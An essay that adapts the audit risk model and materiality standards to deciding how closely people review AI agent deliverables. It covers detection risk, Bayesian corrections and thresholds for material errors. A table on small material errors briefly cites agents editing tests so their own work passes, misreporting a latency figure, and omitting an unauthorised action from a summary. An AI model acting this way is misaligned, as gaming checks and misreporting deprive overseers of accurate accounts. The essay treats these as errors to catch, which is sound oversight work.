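# The audit risk model and materiality as a basis for allocating review effort to AI agent work

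## What auditors do and what a reviewer of agent work faces

Financial auditors use the audit risk model to decide how much evidence to gather before they give an opinion on a company's accounts. The model splits the risk of a wrong opinion into three parts: the chance that a serious error arises, the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and the chance that the auditor misses it too. Materiality is the threshold at which an error is large or serious enough to matter. Auditors can use the two together to spend most of their available hours where a serious error is most likely.

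People who review the work of AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a task over many steps with tools, such as editing files, running code or sending messages. What it hands over at the end, the deliverable, may be a code change, a report, a spreadsheet, a set of ledger entries or a completed action such as a refund. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to accept it. Agents can produce deliverables faster than reviewers can read them, so somebody has to choose what to read closely. Auditors have a well-developed method for making that choice, but they did not develop it for agents. Applying it to agent work is a proposal that needs testing part by part, and some parts fit much better than others.

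### The audit

Management prepares a company's accounts, and an outside auditor gathers evidence and gives an opinion on whether they are fair "in all material respects". The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the US rules for auditing listed companies. Under its *AS 1000* (2024), an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard, an audit depends on management agreeing to prepare the accounts, run the internal controls that keep material errors out, and give the auditor all relevant records and unrestricted access to staff.

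The opinion offers *reasonable assurance*, which the Irish edition and the international original, IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200*, both define as a high but not absolute level of assurance. An auditor reaches it by gathering enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to "an acceptably low level", and most of that evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Similarly, a house surveyor can give a buyer a useful report by checking the loft and testing the walls for damp, without lifting every floorboard. IAASA concludes that a material error discovered later does not by itself show that the audit was bad. The test is whether the procedures suited the circumstances and the evidence was good enough to support the opinion. Reviewers of agent work could use this test almost unchanged.

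Auditors do not check everything, partly because checking takes time and money, and an opinion on the accounts loses value as the accounts age. IAASA does not accept expense as a reason to skip a procedure that has no substitute. Other limits would remain even with an unlimited budget. Accounts contain estimates, such as how much of what customers owe will never be paid, and many of these have a range of acceptable answers that further testing cannot narrow. People also withhold or forge documents. Auditors therefore have to direct more effort to the areas where they most expect material misstatements and less elsewhere, and to test in a way that supports a conclusion about the items they did not examine. They need a rule for deciding how much effort each area gets.

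Software has loosened one of these limits. Some audit departments now run agents over whole populations of transactions instead of samples, and regulators already monitor this shift, according to Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). Automated checks on every invoice still leave work that requires human judgment. If the software flags 400 invoices out of 50,000, a person has to investigate those 400, and the estimates and the forgeries are about as hard to assess as they were before.

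### The vocabulary

A school trip is enough to illustrate the few technical terms. A secretary keeps a list of what 200 families have paid, and a parent looks it over before the school books the coach.

An *assertion* is a specific claim that someone can test. "The Byrnes have paid 40 euros" is an assertion because the bank statement will show whether it is true. A *misstatement* is a difference between an entry and what the entry should be, such as 40 on the list where the bank shows 14. For agent work, the word *error* is enough.

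A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions, alone or together with other misstatements. A shortfall of 26 euros will not change whether the school books the coach, but a shortfall of 2,000 euros might. IAASA counts the nature of a misstatement as well as its size. If the secretary pocketed the 26 euros, the parents would want to know.

Then there are the four risks, which PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) and the Irish standard define in nearly the same way:

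- *Inherent risk* is the susceptibility of an assertion to a material misstatement, before anyone takes the surrounding checks into account. Loose cash at the school gate goes wrong more easily than a bank transfer.
- *Control risk* is the chance that the organisation's own checks will neither prevent such a misstatement nor catch it in time. If the office has a rule that two people count the cash, this is the chance that the second count never happens, or repeats the first mistake.
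- *Detection risk* is the chance that the outside checker's work misses a material misstatement that is there. The parent compares twenty lines with the bank statement and finds nothing wrong, and the list is wrong all the same.
- *Audit risk* is the chance of the bad outcome as a whole: the parent declares the list sound when it contains a material misstatement.

Detection can fail in two ways. The faulty line may not be among the twenty that the parent picked, which is *sampling risk*. Or the parent may check the faulty line but misread 14 as 40, which is *nonsampling risk*. Checking more lines reduces sampling risk but does little to reduce nonsampling risk.

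Auditors who put numbers on these risks usually multiply inherent risk, control risk and detection risk to get audit risk, but many don't use numbers. IAASA allows percentages or words, mentions that some auditors find a mathematical model useful for planning, and treats the assessment as a matter of judgment "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". With or without numbers, the auditor assesses inherent risk and control risk but takes them as given, because they belong to the company and exist whether or not an audit takes place. The auditor can change detection risk, and the higher the other two risks are, the less detection risk the auditor can accept and the stronger the evidence has to be.

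Audit risk doesn't include the opposite mistake of declaring sound accounts materially wrong. IAASA calls that risk "ordinarily insignificant", which seems fair for company accounts but less obviously so for agent work. A reviewer who sends back good work several times a day wastes time through caution, and the audit model doesn't account for that loss.

### The reviewer

Suppose a team lead arrives on Monday to find that agents have produced sixty code changes, two research reports and a reconciled ledger over the weekend. At ten minutes each, the code changes alone would take ten hours to review. The team lead will not read them all carefully, even if the team's policy requires it.

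Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the growing volume of code awaiting review threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before AI output becomes too difficult for people to understand, which has been the usual worry in AI safety research. They know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Some of their evidence is testimony, such as an OpenAI researcher's remark that he barely looks at raw code anymore, which describes only one person's practice.

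Public code repositories offer something closer to a measurement of review. There a developer or an agent proposes a change in a *pull request*, which someone then merges into the main code or rejects. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual reading of 364 merged pull requests from agents, 288 of which (79.1%) showed no visible back-and-forth and no edits by a reviewer. Human involvement was visible in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from GitHub's Copilot and in 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among agent pull requests with a recorded review, 57.63% were reviewed only by AI, 8.08% only by humans, and the rest by both.

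A maintainer can read a change, find it fine and merge it without commenting, so these figures don't prove that nobody looked. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* gives the same caveat. It is safer to conclude that the record often gives no way to tell afterwards whether a person read the change.

The problem extends beyond code to auditing itself. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests AI agents on audit workpapers, the files in which auditors document what they checked. Frontier models completed substantial portions of the work, but the results still needed professional review before anyone could use them. On this account, the value of such an assistant depends partly on how easily an auditor can review its work. An agent that is right 95% of the time but leaves no record of its steps may save less work than a somewhat weaker agent whose steps a person can follow.

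The correspondence between the two settings looks like this:

| Financial audit | Review of agent work | Example from agent work |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Deliverable | A code change that adds a discount to an online shop |
| Assertion | Agent's claim | "All tests pass" |
| Client's controls | Automated tests and other built-in checks | A test suite that runs before anyone sees the change |
| Auditor | Reviewer | The engineer who approves the change |
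| User of the accounts | User of the deliverable | The shop that relies on correct prices |

Management is missing from the table because it has no exact counterpart in agent work. The agent prepares the deliverable, as management prepares the accounts, but an agent cannot take responsibility for it as auditing standards require management to do. Bodkin and colleagues would hold whoever directed the work and accepted its results accountable, however much of it the AI did. That is sensible, but it often gives one person both management's job and the auditor's.

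### Where the correspondence is loose

Auditors can turn to a standard-setter on how much evidence is enough, but reviewers of agent work have no comparable body. When US bank regulators revised their guidance on the risks of statistical models, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other instruments address the question only indirectly. Bodkin and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 certifies that an organisation has processes for managing AI, and that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be understandable to the people who oversee them without specifying well how much understanding is enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies assurance levels, an idea borrowed from other industries, to the safety and security practices of AI companies rather than to single deliverables.

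In practice, the rule can be a software setting. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an AI reviewer's approval can count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. The option is off by default, and each team decides whether to turn it on. Each team therefore decides what "acceptably low" risk means for agent work, and some may not have decided.

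The reviewer is often also the person who ordered the work or who will use it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that pull requests from agents are most often examined only by whoever invoked the agent. Self-review is the lowest grade on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for an auditor's independence. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it is in a sense an independent reviewer, since a second pair of eyes has looked at the work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* takes a stricter view: where a repository requires approvals, someone other than the person who asked Copilot for the change has to approve it. Applying that rule depends on knowing who gave the approval. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, reports approvals submitted under a person's credentials, which leaves it unclear what a name on an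 approval proves.

This has advantages as well as drawbacks. A company's auditor has to guess what thousands of strangers would consider important, whereas someone who ordered a spreadsheet for a pricing decision knows which cells the decision depends on. That person can also lower the inherent risk directly by giving the agent a smaller task or clearer instructions. But the same person wants the work to be finished and may have a deadline.

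The last difference is that an agent may repeat the same error many times, whereas ten clerks entering invoices by hand will make assorted mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions with no approval in between. If an agent like this applies the wrong tax rate to one supplier, it may do so on every invoice from that supplier. A 3-euro error is too small to matter on one invoice, but over 5,000 invoices it adds up to 15,000 euros. A reviewer needs to spot the error on only one of those invoices to find it on all of them, but will miss it entirely if the sample includes none from that supplier.

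Agents do not always repeat themselves, however. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), 4 of 32 runs of the same change-request task caused damage (12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 29%). If the true rate is one in eight and the runs are independent, a single trial run has a seven in eight chance of causing no damage, and eight trial runs in a row have about a one in three chance. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that an agent's errors scatter the way a clerk's do, or that an agent will get a task right today because it did yesterday.

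## The audit risk formula

Written as a formula, the multiplication of the three component risks is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AR is audit risk, IR is inherent risk, CR is control risk and DR is detection risk, each a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent reconciles bank statements with a company's ledger, and the job is so hard that 80% of the reconciliations contain a material error. An automated check misses half of these errors, and the reviewer misses one in eight of the errors that get past the check. Out of 1,000 reconciliations, 800 start out wrong, 400 are still wrong after the check and 50, or 5%, are still wrong after the review. Multiplying IR, CR and DR gives the same AR, 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.125 = 0.05.

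Auditors mostly use the formula in the other direction. They assess inherent risk and control risk, decide how much audit risk is acceptable, and solve for detection risk:

DR = AR / (IR × CR)

With audit risk at 5%, inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, the acceptable detection risk is 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50), or 12.5%. The reviewer has to catch seven of every eight material errors that get past the automated check. Without the check, control risk would be 100%, and the reviewer would have to catch fifteen of every sixteen material errors.

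Under the PCAOB's current US rules, auditors lower detection risk by changing the nature, timing and extent of their procedures. A reviewer could rerun the reconciliation instead of reading it, check the final version instead of a draft, or check more entries. Turning 12.5% into a number of entries requires some sampling theory.

The assessment applies to one assertion at a time. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, compares a bank that holds securities with a firm that makes concrete road supports weighing at least two tons each. The bank has the higher inherent risk for the assertion that the assets exist, because securities are much easier to steal. The concrete firm may have the higher risk for the assertion that the assets are valued correctly, because anyone can look up the price of a security, while the supports contain special steel bought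 by the kilogram in a foreign currency. Similarly, an agent's claims that "all tests pass" and that "the discount applies to the right customers" may concern the same code change but can carry very different risks.

### How the standards came to state it

Prinsloo (2008), in *The Development and Evaluation of Risk-Based Audit Approaches*, traces the formula to a statistical sampling approach by Elliott and Rogers. An early version appeared in the appendix to *Audit sampling* (1981), the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' (AICPA) standard SAS 39. It multiplied control risk by the risks of two kinds of audit test and had no term for inherent risk. Leslie reports that, according to a footnote, inherent risk was difficult and potentially costly to quantify, so the model implicitly set it at 100%. SAS 47, AICPA's *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983), added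 inherent risk as a separate factor.

The familiar 5% comes from the same appendix. Leslie suspects it was only an illustration, but it seems to have become a standard. A team that reviews agent work has no particular reason to adopt it.

The multiplication still appears in the US rules for listed companies, in the appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, while *AS 1101* expresses the relation only in words. The international standard, ISA 200, makes the arithmetic optional, including in the Irish regulator's 2026 edition. In the United States, SAS 145 brought the rules on assessing risk closer to the international ones. According to TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement*, it did not change the core of the model, in which the risk of material misstatement is the product of inherent risk and control risk.

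### Setting the risks at 100%

The PCAOB's *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, a later version of SAS 47 that is no longer in force, had auditors set inherent risk at the maximum whenever assessing it would take more effort than it could save in testing. It also had them set control risk at the maximum if the controls were unlikely to work or would take too long to evaluate.

With inherent risk and control risk both at 100%, the acceptable detection risk equals the audit risk, 5%. The reviewer has to catch nineteen of every twenty material errors, with no allowance for an easy task or a good test suite. For a single deliverable, the only drawback is extra review time. But if a team lead rates both risks at 100% for all sixty code changes, each change gets the same 5% detection risk, and the formula is no use for deciding which ones to read closely.

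Low assessments carry the opposite danger of too little review. If inherent risk and control risk are both 20%, their product is 4%, already below the 5% target, and the formula gives an impossible detection risk of 125%. Read literally, this means nobody needs to review the work. The PCAOB required auditors to have a basis for any assessment below the maximum, and did not let them rely on the two assessments alone where material misstatements could exist. According to Leslie, some members of the AICPA task force on materiality and audit risk worried that auditors competing on price would use inherent risk to justify doing less. A team with a deadline and an agent that usually does well might be tempted to do the same.

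### Analytical procedures and tests of details

Auditors have two broad ways to look for a misstatement. An analytical procedure compares a figure with what the auditor would expect it to be. If 200 families each owe 40 euros for a school trip, the total should be 8,000 euros, and a total of 6,500 means that something needs explaining. A test of details examines individual items, such as one family's payment on the bank statement. PCAOB therefore splits detection risk in two:

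AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AP is the chance that the analytical procedures (and any other relevant tests) miss a material misstatement that the controls have already missed. TD is the chance that the test of details misses it after the controls and those other procedures have missed it. In the reconciliation example, the product of AP and TD must be 12.5%. If the reviewer first compares the agent's closing balance with the bank's, and expects this to expose half of the remaining errors, the acceptable risk for the test of details rises to 25%.

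The PCAOB gives a table of such values for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%. If the controls and the analytical procedures catch no misstatements, the test of details can miss no more than 5% of them. If the controls miss half and the analytical procedures miss 30%, the test can miss up to 33%. If the controls miss 10% and the analytical procedures miss half, the auditor may not need a test of details.

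A quick comparison can therefore save a lot of reading, but only if it can expose the errors that matter. Comparing balances would not reveal that two payments had been posted to each other's accounts, because the total would still be right. The table is also based on the assumption that nonsampling risk is negligible, which may not be true for a tired reviewer.

### The chance that accepted work is wrong

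The main theoretical objection to the formula is that it gives a *joint probability* when the reviewer needs a *conditional probability*. The product is the chance that a deliverable contains a material error and everyone misses it. After finishing a check, the reviewer wants to know the chance that this deliverable contains a material error given that the review found none.

The 1,000 reconciliations show the difference. After the automated check, 400 are wrong and 600 are right, if every error that the check catches gets repaired. The reviewer catches 350 of the 400 and accepts the other 50. If the reviewer also accepts all 600 sound ones, the accepted pile holds 650 reconciliations, and 50 of them are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating a probability on evidence, gives the same figure:

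IR × CR × DR / (IR × CR × DR + 1 − IR × CR) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.60) = 7.7%

So when a reviewer plans for 5%, 7.7% of the accepted work is wrong. To lower that to 5%, the reviewer would have to cut detection risk from 12.5% to about 7.9%.

Leslie uses a similar correction but counts only work that never had an error as sound, so he replaces 1 − IR × CR with 1 − IR. With the same numbers, his version gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. Which figure is right depends on what happens to the 400 errors that the automated check catches. If the agent repairs them and returns the deliverables to the pile, 7.7% is right. If those deliverables go elsewhere, the reviewer sees only 600 reconciliations, of which 400 are wrong, and 20% of those accepted are wrong.

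Leslie compared the simple product with his version for a case in which the controls miss 30% of material errors, the analytical procedures miss 40% and the tests of details miss 25%:

| Inherent risk | Simple product | Chance of a material error after a clean result (Leslie) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.50% | 2.91% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.26% |
| 90% | 2.70% | 21.26% |
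| 100% | 3.00% | 100% |

The correction makes little difference when errors are rare. But as inherent risk rises from 75% to 100%, the simple product rises by less than one percentage point, while the conditional risk rises from 8% to 100%. It reaches 100% in the last row because someone who already knows that the work contains an error should not be reassured by failing to find it.

The choice also changes how much auditors test. At an inherent risk of 75% and a target of 3%, Leslie found that his version required more than twice as large a sample as the SAS 47 formula. He concluded that SAS 47 gave auditors too much credit for low inherent risk and dangerously ignored high inherent risk. SAS 39 had stated that the true risk would ordinarily be lower than the calculated one, but on Leslie's figures this stops being true once inherent risk passes about 50%. A Canadian auditing study group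 recommended the Bayesian version. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) still described the United States and Britain as using the simple product and Canada as using the Bayesian model.

Even the corrected figure is rough, because it is calculated as if every deliverable were either perfect or wrong by exactly the material amount. When Leslie let the size of the error vary, with most of the probability near the threshold, the 8.26% in the table rose to 24.64%. A clean sample is good evidence against a material error only if work without one usually produces a clean sample, and work with many small errors often doesn't.

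Cushing and Loebbecke (1983), whom Leslie quotes at length, advised against using the SAS 39 formula when the auditor thinks a material error is likely. They also pointed out that none of the literature they surveyed explained how to combine the results for separate accounts into one risk for the whole, and that the component risks are not independent. The Journal of Accountancy makes the related point that auditors should assign the same controls a higher control risk at an inherently riskier firm. Leslie accepted the advice about likely errors, but thought that Cushing and Loebbecke had attributed the American formula to the Canadians and overlooked an existing method for combining results.

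Kinney examined the formula in 1983 and again in 1989, in a paper on "achieved audit risk", the risk that remains once the results are known. Prinsloo summarises an objection, roughly that an auditor who multiplies the risks can still understate the overall risk if the list of possible outcomes is incomplete or the plan has to change partway. Such outcomes are common in agent work. For example, a reviewer finds one wrong entry, the agent fixes it, and the reviewer accepts the new version. Neither 5% nor 7.7% describes the remaining risk in that deliverable, because the first error may be a sign of others and the repair may have introduced a new one.

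The formula also leaves out false alarms. Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, shows that the conditional risk depends both on how often a test misses a real error and on how often it rejects sound work. If the reviewer wrongly sends back a fifth of the 600 sound reconciliations, the accepted pile shrinks to 530 but still contains 50 wrong ones, and the risk rises from 7.7% to 9.4%. Excessive caution can therefore make the accepted work slightly worse on average, at least until the rejected work comes back.

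Auditors commonly start with a small sample and enlarge it if they find errors. Leslie suggests doing the reverse in the cases where the formula does worst, so that an auditor who expects a material error keeps looking if the small sample turns up nothing. A reviewer who has good reason to think that an agent can't do a task should probably also keep looking if a first check finds no errors.

### Ignorance and evidence of error

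A reviewer may set inherent risk at 100% because they know the work is wrong, or because they know nothing about it and chose the maximum out of caution. In both cases, the Bayesian formula gives a 100% chance of error even after a clean review. Most auditors who write 100% presumably do so for the second reason.

Belief functions, from Dempster and Shafer's theory of evidence, separate the two. A person assigns some support to "no material error", some to "material error", and leaves the rest uncommitted. The *plausibility* of an error is the support for "material error" plus the uncommitted part. For an agent with no track record, the support for an error is 0% and the plausibility of an error is 100%.

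Srivastava and Shafer (1992) applied this to auditing and, as *Audit Risk Formula with Mixed Evidence* explains, showed that each term in the AICPA formula can be read as a plausibility. In the reconciliation example, the nature of the task gives 20% support to "no material error", the automated check gives 50% and the review gives 87.5%. The uncommitted parts are 80%, 50% and 12.5%, which multiply to 5% if the pieces of evidence are independent. The reviewer then has 95% support for "no material error", no support for "material error", and 5% uncommitted. On this reading, the original arithmetic is right, and setting inherent risk at a cautious 100% does no harm.

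The agreement holds only while all the evidence is favourable. Every factor in the audit formula is at most 1, so adding another can never raise the result. Suppose the agent's log shows that it skipped a step, and the reviewer takes this as 30% support for an error. Dempster's rule for combining evidence discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left. This raises the plausibility of an error from 5% to about 7% and gives about 2% positive support for one. To raise the risk in the simple formula, the reviewer would have to change one of the original assessments.

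Srivastava and Shafer also gave formulas for combining evidence at the level of the assertion, the account and the financial statements as a whole, which the AICPA model leaves to judgment. However, a plausibility of 5% does not predict that five of every hundred accepted deliverables will be wrong, so a team can't check it simply by counting errors. The numbers for support also come from judgment. Bayes' rule is the better choice when a team has a long record of one agent's errors on one kind of task, but belief functions more accurately represent how little is known about a new agent.

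### Low, medium and high

Defenders of the formula can reply that much of this criticism reads it too literally. According to the PCAOB, it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering everything that affects the component risks. It helps an auditor plan the audit, and the auditor later forms an opinion from all the evidence. Prinsloo likewise concludes from the critiques that auditors should use the model only for planning.

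The reply is fair for small differences, since nobody knows inherent risk precisely enough for the difference between 5% and 5.5% to matter much. It works less well when errors are likely, because the formula then leads the auditor to plan too little work. Leslie also argued that auditors should plan and evaluate with the same model, because otherwise an auditor who finds no errors assumes that the target has been met.

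In practice, few auditors may have been multiplying anything. Leslie wrote in 1984 that only a small minority of practitioners used even the simple models. Prinsloo found that practitioners prefer to assess the risks as low, medium or high, because the components are complex and hard to separate. The labels avoid a false impression of precision, but they lose information, and some assumed numbers show how much. Let low mean 10% to 30%, medium 30% to 70% and high 70% to 100%, with a target audit risk of 5%:

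| Inherent risk and control risk | Product of the two | Acceptable detection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low and low | 1% to 9% | 56% to no review at all |
| High and low | 7% to 30% | 17% to 71% |
| Medium and medium | 9% to 49% | 10% to 56% |
| High and high | 49% to 100% | 5% to 10% |

"High and high" is still a useful instruction, since the reviewer has to catch at least nine of every ten errors wherever in the high range the true values lie. "Medium and medium" is nearly useless because it covers both deliverables that need a careful reading and ones where the reviewer can miss half the errors. It also overlaps almost entirely with "high and low", so a reviewer can't use the labels to decide which of two deliverables, one with each rating, should get the next hour of review. Many of a reviewer's hard choices are probably in this middle range.

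Labels are also difficult to prove wrong. If a reviewer assesses an agent's error rate at 30% and 40 of the next 100 deliverables contain a material error, the assessment was probably too low, but the same result wouldn't show whether a rating of "medium" was wrong. A team can keep the convenience of labels and avoid most of this problem by writing down a percentage range for each label and comparing it with the observed error rate.

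## Deciding which errors are material

The risks in the audit formula all concern material errors, so nobody can estimate them before deciding what counts as material. If every typo counts, almost every long report contains an error and inherent risk is close to 100%. The same agent may have an inherent risk of 5% if only errors that would change someone's decision count.

### The reasonable user

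The American test of materiality comes from a takeover dispute. National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries, and the two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve an exchange of their shares. A shareholder sued, partly because the document sent to voters did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The appeal court held that a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected "might" as too low a bar and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote.

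A fact is material if it would have carried real weight in the shareholder's thinking, given the "total mix" of information available, even if it would not have changed the vote. TSC's shareholders already knew that National owned 34% of the company and had nominated five of its ten directors, so the Court declined to treat the chairman's other job as obviously material.

The justices also worried that, if the threshold for materiality were too low, managers afraid of being sued might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A reviewer who reports forty stray commas alongside one wrong price creates much the same problem for whoever has to fix the work.

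Twelve years later, in Basic v. Levinson (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court dealt with events that may never happen. Basic Incorporated had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, and shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure. The Court rejected this rule because any single cut-off would cover too much or too little. Instead, it weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. A merger can end a small company's existence, so it may be material while it is still unlikely.

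Many agent errors are uncertain in the same way. Suppose one coding error has a 2% chance of destroying records worth 500,000 euros, and another will certainly cost 300 euros in support calls. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected loss of 10,000 euros for the first and 300 euros for the second. The Court described balancing the two factors and did not prescribe multiplication, but multiplying is a reasonable start when someone can estimate both the probability and the loss.

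The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the accounting rules used in much of the world outside the United States, treats information as material if it is likely to influence users' decisions, much as the auditing standards do. In 2018 the IASB made clear that obscuring information can be material, as well as omitting or misstating it. An agent that mentions a failed test on page 47 of a 60-page report may well have obscured it.

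### The customary percentages

Auditors need a numerical materiality threshold before they start testing. The committee of European audit regulators (CEAOB, 2022) describes how, in theory, they set it. They identify what users of the financial statements commonly need to know, choose the benchmark that matters most to those users, such as profit or revenue, and take an appropriate percentage of its value.

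The best-known percentage is 5% of pre-tax profit. Other rules of thumb are 0.5% of total assets, 1% of equity and 1% of revenue. For a company with a pre-tax profit of 1 million euros, assets of 12 million, equity of 5 million and revenue of 20 million, they give these thresholds:

| Rule of thumb | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% of pre-tax profit | 50,000 euros |
| 0.5% of total assets | 60,000 euros |
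| 1% of equity | 50,000 euros |
| 1% of revenue | 200,000 euros |

An error of 100,000 euros is therefore material by three of the rules and immaterial by the fourth. If profit falls to 100,000 euros the next year, the first threshold drops to 5,000 euros, while the revenue threshold may hardly change.

These percentages are conventions. The international standard on materiality permits benchmarks but prescribes no formula. According to a literature review by Litlabø et al., pre-tax income is still the most common benchmark, though auditors often adjust it for other factors. In *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2019) used PCAOB data to examine the thresholds that US auditors had set. The thresholds varied with income, revenue and assets, so they did not appear to be simply 5% of pre-tax income. The weight of each measure depended on the client,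 including how well it was performing.

Most agent work, including research reports and code changes, has no accepted benchmark for materiality. A threshold such as "5% of the sentences" would be a poor one, because a single wrong sentence can ruin a report that twenty clumsy ones might not harm.

### Small errors that matter

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the country's securities markets. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), usually called SAB 99, is the standard warning against relying on the 5% rule. It gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a formal rule. The staff accept 5% as a first step but say that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They list nine considerations that may make a small misstatement material. Most have a fairly close equivalent in agent work:

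| Consideration in SAB 99 | Possible equivalent in agent work |
|---|---|
| The item can be measured precisely, or is an estimate | A wrong sum is harder to excuse than a forecast that misses |
| It masks a change in a trend | Dropped rows hide a fall in sales |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | A page loads in 205 milliseconds, the limit is 200, and the agent reports 198 |
| It turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse | A project that loses money appears to break even |
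| It concerns an important part of the business | The error is in a small module that takes payments |
| It affects compliance with regulations | Personal data stays on file a day too long |
| It affects compliance with a loan or other contract | A service falls just short of its promised availability |
| It increases managers' pay | An agent edits a test so that its own work passes |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | An agent leaves an unauthorised action out of its summary |

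The staff also do not assume that small intentional misstatements are immaterial. A manager who shifts earnings by a small amount presumably believes that investors will care about the result. This reasoning applies only partly to agents, because their intentions are much harder to establish. A reviewer can still ask whether an error makes the agent's work look finished or successful.

The list is less useful for excusing a large error. In *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022) gives the view of the SEC's accounting staff that qualitative reasons for calling an error immaterial become less convincing as the error grows. Companies had argued to the staff that investors ignore certain lines in the accounts, or that other companies had made the same mistake. Munter rejects both arguments and adds that an error isn't immaterial just because no one intended to mislead. Reviewers of agent work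 will probably hear versions of all three arguments.

The materiality threshold is for deciding how hard to look for errors, not whether to correct one that someone has already found. US companies must keep reasonably accurate books even where the errors are immaterial, and in the SEC staff's view, leaving an error in place is unlikely to be reasonable when correcting it costs little. Similarly, if a reviewer notices a misspelt customer name that the agent can correct in ten seconds, the agent should do so.

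### Whether auditors and users agree

The test depends on what users care about, but auditors usually apply it without asking them. Messier, Martinov-Bennie and Eilifsen (2005), in *A review and integration of empirical research on materiality*, qualitatively reviewed the research since 1982 and concluded that several new and important areas still needed study. Vance (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis Of Empirical Materiality Studies*, followed with a quantitative analysis of 42 American studies, covering 14,033 judgments by 6,762 people.

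On average, people in these studies set the threshold at 8.52% of net income. Auditors averaged 9.18%, while managers, controllers and board members averaged 7.00%. The average also varied with the subject and was lowest for bribes, at 4.32%. Across the studies, reported thresholds ran from 0.44% to 54.64%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone imagines the same reasonable person.

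Part of the gap from 5% comes from measuring against net income instead of pre-tax profit. If tax takes a quarter of profit, 5% of pre-tax profit equals 6.7% of net income. The data are also rough, because Vance had to read some values off graphs and convert others with an assumed tax rate. Thresholds inferred from real audit files and accounts averaged 11.76%, compared with 7.52% in experiments. Vance suggests that people in experiments may give the answer they think the researcher wants, with no client pressing them to accept larger errors.

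Managers and directors are responsible for the accounts, so their average is weak evidence of what investors consider material. Doxey and Sealy compared auditors with users directly in an experiment, which they summarise in *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Users rated every kind of disclosure as more material than auditors did. Auditors, but not users, also gave more weight to disclosures in numbers than to disclosures in words. *Asymmetric Investor Materiality and the Effects of Disclosure* also reports that non-professional investors set lower thresholds than auditors typically use, and that they set lower thresholds for bad news than for good.

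If reviewers of agent work share the auditors' habits, they will accept some errors that users would have wanted to know about, especially errors in words rather than numbers. Many agent errors are in words, such as a misdescribed source or a missing warning. But reviewers often work close to the user and can ask which errors matter.

Christensen, Eilifsen and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of audit materiality disclosures on investors’ decision making*, showed 246 professional investors a company's accounts. Some also saw the auditor's materiality threshold, which was either 4% or 10% of pre-tax income. Disclosing the threshold made no difference to whether they raised or cut their investment. Those who saw 10% were slightly more likely to invest than those who saw 4%, although a higher threshold normally means less testing.

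In two follow-up experiments, 91 investors answered three multiple-choice questions about how materiality relates to audit work, each with three possible answers. Nine people answered all three correctly, compared with the three or four expected from guessing. A team lead who asks a colleague "What's your materiality threshold?" is therefore unlikely to get a useful answer. Asking "How far off could this number be before you'd do something different?" should work better.

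### Applying the test to one deliverable

A reviewer can apply the test by naming the user and the decision, then asking whether knowing about the error would change that decision or at least carry real weight in it. Suppose the owner of a bakery asks an agent whether she should rent a second shop, and gives it her sales spreadsheet and the draft lease. She will sign if the new shop's expected profit is at least 2,000 euros a month, and the agent's report puts it at 3,100 euros. The owner is the user and the decision is whether to sign.

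The agent has added up a column of costs incorrectly, and the true profit is 2,800 euros. The error is almost 10% of the reported profit, twice the customary percentage, but the owner would still sign the lease. Had the agent reported 2,050 euros when the truth was 1,950, the error would have been under 5%, and she would have signed a lease that fails her own test. Whether an error is material here depends on how close the figure is to the point at which the decision changes. A reviewer who knows that point can check a figure of 2,050 closely and a figure of 9,000 quickly.

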